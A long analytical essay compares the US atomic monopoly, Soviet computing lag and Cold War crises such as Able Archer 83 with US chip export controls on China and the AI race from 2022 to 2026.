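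Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic attack, and the monopoly did not stop Stalin from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe. In June 1948 Stalin cut the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Europe as a signal, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The United States did not deploy atomic weapons abroad until April 1951, during the Korean War. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after American and British aircraft had supplied the city for almost a year. The bombers may have discouraged him from shooting at the transport planes, but the airlift's success is enough to explain why he gave up.

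Holloway concludes that the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war and also less willing to compromise. The monopoly's clearest benefit was that it gave the United States more confidence and made it more willing to promise to defend Western Europe, which it did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The monopoly did not force Stalin to give up anything he already held. It may have deterred him from making other moves, but there is no way to know.

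### Why Washington did not attack first

Several people in the American government argued for striking first. In April 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped evaluate the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, wrote a secret memorandum in favour of a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that a state commits an act of war when it builds a force meant to destroy another state, so attacking it first is self-defence. In 1950 he recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". By the time Anderson and Matthews spoke out, the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

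In December 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini tests made a more limited proposal, which came closest to official policy. It advised that the United States should be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman's attention. Gentile counts this as support for preventive war, but much of it was about pre-emption in Levy's terms, because the board was mainly worried about a surprise attack. The strategist Bernard Brodie later described the supporters of preventive war as a very small but earnest minority.

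The main military difficulty was that the United States might not have won a war against the Soviet Union quickly. In May 1949 a study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not defeat the country, and might make its people more determined to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. American planners expected to hold Britain and North Africa and then fight their way back into Western Europe, as the Allies had done against Germany.

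A limited attack on the Soviet bomb project was not possible either, because the Americans knew too little about it. Its plants were deep inside the country, and by March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last into the early 1950s, which made the decision whether to attack seem less urgent. This underestimate of Soviet progress may have made war less likely. German generals in 1914 had probably made the opposite mistake, overestimating how fast Russia was catching up.

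Many Americans also thought it wrong to attack first. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Memoirs are weak evidence of what a president thought at the time, and Gentile warns that Truman's give too much weight to deterrence, when military plans were still about winning a war. But the size of the arsenal alone can't explain his restraint. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 weapons, far more than the Soviet Union, and it still did not attack. The danger to Western Europe and the moral objection remained after the shortage of bombs had ended.

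### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly. The proposal began as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, released that March and written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. He and his colleagues doubted that inspectors could stop governments from cheating if they ran plants capable of making bomb material. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants, leaving countries with safer work such as research. Anyone who found a country running a dangerous plant would then know at once that it had broken the agreement.

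Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added provisions that violators should face punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of the year a United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

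*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several of them discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent.

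The dispute over the order of steps was a commitment problem. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to accept foreign control of its nuclear industry while the United States still had bombs and could back out. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed with no assurance that inspections would follow. The United States would have kept an advantage in either case, because its scientists already knew how to build a bomb. Even a fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, and he was reluctant to let foreign inspectors into his country.

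### The McMahon Act and Britain

While these talks went on, Congress barred officials from sharing information about making bombs with any other country. The ban was part of the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its main author, Senator Brien McMahon. The act also put American nuclear work under a civilian commission and made the government the owner of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion.

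The ban applied even to Britain. The British had put their own bomb project aside in 1943 to join the American one as a junior partner. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that their countries would keep working together after the war, but most members of Congress did not know this when they voted. Some contact continued. According to FAS, American, British and Canadian officials held a conference in November 1947 to discuss which nuclear information to declassify.

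In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb without American help, partly because they did not want to depend on the United States for their defence. Britain tested one in October 1952. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also built a hydrogen bomb. The McMahon Act may have delayed the British, but it also gave a close ally a reason to build its own weapons programme. It came too late to protect the information Soviet spies had already taken.

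### How the Soviet Union caught up

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb and put Lavrentiy Beria, his interior minister, in charge. Soviet agents had already obtained a great deal of information from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bombs. Their most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Two Americans at Los Alamos, Ted Hall and David Greenglass, also passed on secrets.

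The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 with a force of about 22 kilotons. Lobner notes in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test* that it may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb because of Soviet espionage. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb without it, and in 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful.

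Spies could not supply uranium or plutonium. The Soviet Union still had to find ore and build a reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, and its first test came twenty months later than the government had planned. The Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the end of December 1949.

American intelligence nevertheless expected the process to take much longer. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces its estimates.

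| Date of estimate | When the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The last estimate, made five days before the Soviet test, gave a most probable date that was almost four years too late. The analysts' main error was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. They thought the United States and Britain had crippled the Soviet project by buying up high-grade ore around the world and restricting exports of equipment, and they relied on prewar geological surveys that did not show the usable deposits in the Urals.

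The analysts also had evidence that they were wrong. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tonnes of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made no more than five tonnes a year. Each month's shipment was enough to extract up to 60 tonnes of uranium metal. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a programme that large.

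The analysts also based their timetable on the American project. Steury points out that this ignored the help the Soviet Union got from spies, published information and captured German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb would work. The analysts knew that Soviet leaders were unhappy with the pace, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The report of the leaders' unhappiness was probably accurate, but a programme could be behind Stalin's schedule and still be years ahead of the CIA's.

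American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the explosion within days. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. The National Security Archive notes that an American estimate three days earlier had put the likely date at mid-1953.

The United States remained superior after its monopoly ended, with 299 weapons in 1950, but the loss of the monopoly changed what both governments expected. In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. It tested its first large one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union matched the design three years later.

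### The debate over striking China

In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking the few plants where China was trying to build a bomb, a much smaller operation than the preventive war discussed in the 1940s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable.

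The Joint Chiefs listed options ranging from propaganda to sabotage, air attack and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, thought open force unrealistic unless the Soviet Union at least approved. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry on a White House meeting that June, which mentions the idea of an "accidental drop" on the plants. In July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained.

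Taiwan offered to help, and its security chief, Chiang Ching-kuo, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the plant at Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but the attack would take so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

The strongest arguments against a strike came from Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. He expected China's bomb to make little difference to the balance of power, because the United States could destroy China and China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the bomb by perhaps four or five years. It might miss some of the plants, and China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He did see a real benefit in removing India's most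 immediate reason to build a bomb.

Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) recounts that on 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear program by the United States alone. They still hoped for joint action with the Soviet Union, which never agreed to it. Johnson was also campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

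The bomb contained enriched uranium, though American analysts had expected plutonium. They had wrongly identified Baotou as the place where China was making plutonium, and an attack there would have missed the plant at Lanzhou that enriched the uranium. Robert Johnson's forecast held up fairly well, since China kept a small arsenal for decades, though India tested a nuclear device in 1974. His argument also fits Levy's theory that a state has little motive for preventive war if it expects to lose little power.

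### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz finds that scholars usually justify comparing AI to nuclear physics because both have civilian and military uses, could do great harm and matter to the balance of power. The monopoly years also resemble a race in AI because the leader relied on secrecy and did not know how long its lead would last. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would not stop key ideas in AI from leaking. Rival teams would stay close behind, so a developer should not put off safety research expecting to have time for it at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy makes it harder for an organisation to think through its decisions and for rivals to trust each other.

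But the Soviet Union, which had the stolen bomb design in 1945, needed four more years to build a bomb, mostly to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals the trained parameters of an AI model has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. AI therefore has no exact equivalent to controls on uranium. Controls on advanced chips come closest, because developers need huge numbers of chips to train a frontier model and few companies can make them. But Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nothing in nuclear history corresponds to the release of a model's parameters.

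AI also differs from atomic technology in who owns it. The McMahon Act could give the government ownership of all American fissile material because the government had paid for the whole industry. Private companies build most advanced AI and sell access to it, including to foreign customers. A government that wants to withhold a capability therefore has to take a product away from people who already use it, as the United States did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign users of two AI models.

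AI is also a general-purpose technology. The bomb was so destructive that Truman found little use for it short of a world war, which is one reason the monopoly won so few concessions. A lead in AI could be more useful day to day, because a state can use it for ordinary economic growth or spying without crossing a line as obvious as a nuclear attack.

Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. It gives analysts a vocabulary, which appears in recent proposals to deter a rival's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and it helps them avoid repeating plans that have failed before. It also shows that governments have seriously discussed ideas as radical as international ownership of a technology. These uses are reasonable, but the comparison can't support forecasts. The atomic monopoly happened only once, so it can't show how often such a monopoly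 would end without war.

The lessons drawn from nuclear history also depend on the period chosen. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares AI with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues for arms control between the United States and China. By then the two nuclear superpowers had good reason to fear each other's weapons. Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear states all regarded nuclear war as unacceptable and knew that the others did too. Boudreaux and colleagues think the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Governments do not yet agree as much about the dangers of AI, and a state that is behind may see a proposed freeze on development much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan.

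## The Soviet Union's lag in computing and its retreat

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear missiles, but it was far behind in computing. Computers are a general-purpose technology, so this lag threatened the Soviet economy as well as the armed forces. Soviet leaders tried to catch up by copying, buying and stealing Western technology. In the early 1980s some may have feared that the Americans would use their growing lead to attack. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, the Soviet Union cut its commitments and gave up control of Eastern Europe without a war.

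### Copying the IBM System/360

In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another. This was becoming a problem because large enterprises had begun to install computerised control systems, which increasingly needed common standards, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. By 1967 the Soviet leadership had accepted that its efforts to speed up computer development had failed and that the gap with the leading countries was still growing. It decided to build its own family of compatible computers, called Ryad ("row") or the Unified System.

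It is unclear when Moscow chose IBM's design. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, gives the official date as December 1969, when the Soviet Union agreed to build the machines jointly with five allies. But he reports that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about five years earlier. If that is right, some Soviet planners wanted to copy the System/360 almost as soon as it appeared.

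The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* says that copying IBM's machines was meant to save time and money and would let Soviet users run the many programs already written for those machines. Copying also gave the Soviet Union and its allies a common standard, so they could divide up the work. The first Soviet models were to perform 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations a second. Levin's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* records that factories in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow made them.

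The programme saved less time than its planners had hoped. The CIA found it at least three years behind schedule, with large-scale production several years away. IBM had announced the System/360's successor in 1970. Soviet engineers had to reproduce each new IBM feature with worse components, so they could hardly overtake the company they were copying. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in an American computing journal, judged the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but important to the Soviet bloc, which now had a standard range of computers in production.

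Soviet organisations also made little use of computers. In the late 1970s Time magazine reported that the State Bank, the largest bank in the world, had no modern computer system for processing cheques, and that shops did not use computers to track their stock. In 1975 the airline Aeroflot bought two American computers for about $5 million each to handle international bookings, but it had not computerised domestic ones. Ding would expect this slow adoption to matter more than the lack of original designs.

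### Export controls and stolen technology

Western governments coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee of the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Its members agreed on a list of products and data that they would not sell to communist states without a special exception. In late 1973, President Richard Nixon, who was trying to improve relations with Moscow, ordered a review of the rules on computers.

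The review, which Weiss ran and describes in *The Farewell Dossier*, concluded that the Soviet Union was short of both computers and the foreign currency to buy them. It concluded that the Soviet Union would therefore spend what currency it had on the most powerful machines, which it could use to design nuclear weapons and break codes. In March 1974 Nixon approved new rules that allowed the sale of somewhat more powerful computers than before, but banned the largest ones and restricted the technology for making them.

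In 1970 the KGB, the Soviet security service, set up a unit to steal Western science and technology. Its collectors, known as Line X, joined Soviet delegations that visited American companies. In one agricultural delegation of 100 people, about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to the aircraft maker Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up samples of metal. Another group got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before arriving to see nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

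American officials learned the scale of this effort in 1981, when the French president, François Mitterrand, told President Ronald Reagan about a French source in the KGB. The source, code-named Farewell by the French, was Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the stolen material. He had photographed about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers. The documents also showed that Line X had obtained two thirds to three quarters of what Moscow had requested, including material on radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors. Weiss concluded that Soviet military and civilian research depended heavily on Western work.

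Weiss proposed using Moscow's list of unfilled requests to supply products that looked genuine but would later fail. By his account, faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. The CIA also warned NATO governments, and about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were expelled or exposed as a result. Weiss calls the sabotage a great success, but the idea was his and he gives no estimate of the damage.

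### Did the controls widen the gap?

Weiss writes that Soviet computers and microelectronics were more than a decade behind Western standards in the early 1970s. He quotes Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's science adviser, who later put the gap at 15 years. Both figures are rough judgements, but they suggest that the gap did not close and may have grown while the controls were in force.

The best evidence that the controls mattered is that the Soviet Union had no supercomputer. It could not buy one in the West, Line X did not obtain the designs for one, and Soviet engineers had not managed to build one. Sagdeev thought this was the clearest sign of backwardness. CoCom's rules were strictest for supercomputers, much as present American controls concentrate on the most advanced AI chips.

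For ordinary computing, domestic institutions probably mattered more than export controls. Weiss strongly supported the controls, yet he describes Soviet factories with poor quality control, bad organisation and managers who struggled to turn laboratory results into products. If lack of access to Western technology had been the main obstacle, a theft programme that met most of its targets should have narrowed the gap. The Ryad engineers had a successful design to copy and still fell years behind. Even without controls, the shortage of foreign currency would have kept imports small.

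This evidence can't show precisely how much of the lag was due to export controls and how much to weak institutions. CoCom dated from the start of the Cold War, so Soviet computing had no period without export controls to use as a comparison. The controls and weak institutions also made each other worse, because an industry that wastes much of its own research needs imports more.

### The KGB's score for Soviet power

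In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) recounts that Soviet intelligence went on alert that year for signs of a surprise attack. The new collection programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

The KGB also had a computer model that compared Soviet and American power. The main account of it is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was mostly declassified in 2015. According to the Board, the model went into use in 1979 and drew on 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because such factors had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees updated it, and its results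 reportedly went to the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, once a month.

The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score reported for 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which Soviet security could not be guaranteed |

The KGB at first hoped that technical progress would raise the score, but the score fell. A partly censored passage of the report mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score dropping below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made such a plan or that the model was linked to military operations.

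The model assumed that the United States might attack if it became much stronger overall, which was doubtful while the Soviet Union could still retaliate. The Board estimated that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered about 1,500 warheads, or about a quarter of the 6,100 they needed for their wartime objectives. That would have been a disaster for the United States, whatever the model's score. In September 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, wrote that the side under attack would always have enough weapons left to do "unacceptable damage".

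But Soviet leaders had reason to worry about how long this would last. The United States was developing more accurate missiles that could destroy Soviet ones in their silos, and in March 1983 Reagan announced a programme to build defences against any that survived. That year NATO was also preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Their range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500, and Soviet planners thought the missiles would cut the warning of an attack on the city to about eight minutes.

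RYAN's reporting system could also strengthen these fears. Moscow told its officers abroad to watch for signs such as blood drives and unusual activity at banks and slaughterhouses. Some officers in London thought the idea was mistaken, but they reported what Moscow wanted. When they passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

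### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. That year NATO also used new message formats and simulated the move from normal readiness to full alert. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

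The Soviet response was unusual. The Board reports that the Soviet air force suspended nearly all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, moved nuclear weapons to some units by helicopter and put aircraft on 30 minutes' notice. General Leonard Perroots, then an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, later wrote that one Soviet air army's alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". At the time, he had decided not to recommend raising the American alert.

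The Board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely come to fear an American attack, though it found the depth of their concern about the exercise "difficult to gauge". It also criticised American intelligence for dismissing that fear in 1984. The Board argued that analysts should have considered the danger of being wrong, even if propaganda seemed the most likely explanation.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles rejects the idea of a near-war. He uses East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet records to argue that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German officials that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The Warsaw Pact services did not settle their final list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

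Miles also finds no sign that Soviet leaders were alarmed. East German planners knew the exercise's script in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The first Politburo meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business, although the Politburo had held an emergency meeting about the airliner. Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention. Miles traces most of the near-war story to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain and who could not have known what the Soviet general staff was thinking.

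The two sides even disagree about when the alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, which would be odd if Soviet commanders feared a real attack. The Board says only that it had ended by 11 November.

The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, still holds that Soviet military leaders were genuinely afraid. It cites a confidential analysis from February 1984 in which the general staff wrote that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. It also reports that the State Department removed Perroots's memorandum and related records from an official history.

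Miles has the better case on whether the Politburo considered launching a war, because he draws on Soviet records, of which the Board had few. But the KGB's archives remain closed, and his evidence about RYAN mostly concerns its list of warning signs rather than the model that compared the two countries' power. Some Soviet commanders could also have taken precautions against a surprise attack without their political leaders expecting one. The false alarm of 26 September, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, supports Miles's view. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it, and the general staff accepted his judgement. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that this incident may show more about the stability of deterrence than Able Archer does.

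By Miles's account, Andropov feared losing without a war more than he feared war itself. In July 1981 he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start it. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to put the Soviet Union in checkmate. The declining state in Fearon's model also fears losing without a war.

Reagan came to believe that Soviet leaders really were afraid. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that his government should tell them nobody intended to attack. Torigian notes that this belief was one reason Reagan sought a more stable relationship. The scare may therefore have improved relations even if the danger was smaller than Reagan thought.

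### Why the Soviet Union retreated

In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing II, and the next year he announced that he would cut 500,000 troops. Soviet forces left Afghanistan in February 1989, and later that year he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Retrenchment is a common response to decline, as MacDonald and Parent found, but few great powers have given up so much so quickly in peacetime.

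*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) argues that economic pressure explains most of the Soviet retreat. Western companies were increasingly spreading research and production across several countries, which let them share the cost of new technology. The Soviet bloc was largely shut out of this system, so its isolation became more costly, especially in fields such as computing. In Brooks and Wohlforth's view, Gorbachev's new ideas about security resulted mainly from these pressures and aren't a separate explanation for the retreat.

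Scholars who emphasise ideas and leadership reply that economic decline did not dictate how Moscow would respond. Soviet leaders had known about the lag in computing since the 1960s, yet they expanded their influence abroad in the 1970s and invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Andropov's advisers had persuaded him that the country would keep falling behind in economic power and science, but the Soviet Union still increased its purchases of military equipment by 5 to 10% in 1983. Some Soviet intelligence officials already thought Gorbachev was different. The Board reports that they expected he might even "surrender", by which they meant withdraw from the empire, if conditions kept getting worse.

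The economic account can answer part of this objection. A lag in a general-purpose technology takes decades to weaken a state, and high oil prices helped hide the Soviet Union's problems until prices fell sharply in 1986. Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, were also seriously ill and ruled for only about 28 months between them. But economic pressure doesn't explain why Gorbachev let Eastern Europe go when Soviet troops could still have kept some of its governments in power. In *Ideology and the Cold War*, Wohlforth himself calls a simple contrast between ideology and power too rough. By the late 1980s, any Soviet leader would probably have retrenched to some extent, but a retreat on this scale depended heavily on Gorbachev.

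Nuclear weapons made the retreat less dangerous. Soviet leaders had valued Eastern Europe partly as a buffer against another invasion like Germany's in 1941. With thousands of nuclear warheads, the Soviet Union could lose the buffer and still deter an attack on its own territory. Nuclear weapons also made preventive war hopeless, because American missile submarines at sea would have survived a Soviet first strike and could have destroyed the Soviet Union in return.

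These weapons did not cause the retreat, since Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader in the 1970s, also had a large arsenal and used the security it gave him to expand. The weapons reassured Soviet leaders only as long as enough of the arsenal could survive a first strike. When that seemed less certain in the early 1980s, the Soviet navy worked to cut the time its on-duty submarines needed to launch their missiles from four hours to 20 minutes. This made the missiles harder to destroy in a surprise attack but left less time to discover that an alarm was false.

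## American chip controls and Chinese AI models, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips needed to train and run advanced AI. Like CoCom's limits on supercomputers, these controls are a leading state's attempt to slow a rival. But China is better placed than the Soviet Union was, because it has dozens of companies that build AI models and can obtain American capabilities in several ways that chip rules don't affect. In July 2026 China's best models seemed to be only weeks behind American ones. By December the gap looked much larger, partly because one of the main tests had changed.

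### The companies that make AI chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, along with nearly all of the other most advanced chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells those machines. American and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

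Because each step depends on so few companies, a government that controls one of them can stop a buyer from getting finished chips. The United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. TSMC uses American equipment and software, so Washington can forbid it to make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese chipmakers therefore use older machines and print the same layer several times, which costs more and produces more faulty chips. The world's reliance on TSMC also means that countries have more to lose from any conflict over Taiwan.

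### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making advanced chips. The stated purpose was to stop China from using such chips to develop weapons, improve military planning or abuse human rights.

The 2022 controls applied only to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole. The new test relied mainly on total processing performance, the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The bureau also began to require a licence for sales to companies with headquarters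 in China, wherever their offices were. It repeated this requirement in May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which suggests that some sellers had ignored or misread the rule.

In December 2024 the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment. The bureau aimed to keep China's own chip industry from making advanced chips for weapons and military AI.

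In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its last major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which divided countries into three tiers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception that let 18 allies and partners buy advanced chips without a licence. Most other countries could buy limited amounts, and states under an American arms embargo, including China, stayed barred. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Bureau described its aim as "the responsible diffusion and use of AI", which in practice meant selling chips abroad while keeping them from reaching China through third countries.

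In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with the many countries in the middle tier. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and several American partners had protested against the rule.

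The administration then allowed some sales to China itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the American government. He said this would support American jobs and manufacturing while protecting national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse a licence for such chips, but would now judge each application separately. The change applied only to the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, so Nvidia's newest products stayed off limits.

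The policy became stricter again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Chinese companies that could not buy American chips had been renting them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other embargoed states.

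The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, is rated at about 15,800, so a data centre can rent roughly 760 of them to such customers without triggering the rule. For comparison, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 similar chips to train the model that made it famous. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a large training run between sites.

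According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sold there may end up in China, though it exempts many sales to American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence. The rule formally repealed most of the 2025 diffusion framework, including its control on model parameters.

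### Channels that chip rules do not reach

Building a good AI model depends heavily on knowledge, much of which researchers publish. A Chinese team can read about a new training method within days, and American companies have adopted published Chinese methods too. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million in chip time, excluding research and failed experiments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A follower can avoid much of this cost because it knows which methods worked and can use cheaper versions of them. A limited supply of chips is therefore less of an obstacle to catching up than to leading.

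Open weights spread capability even more directly. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run it. American companies such as Meta pioneered this practice, but Chinese companies now lead it, so capability mostly spreads this way from China to everyone else. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer can't withdraw such a model or monitor its use, and that users can remove its safeguards.

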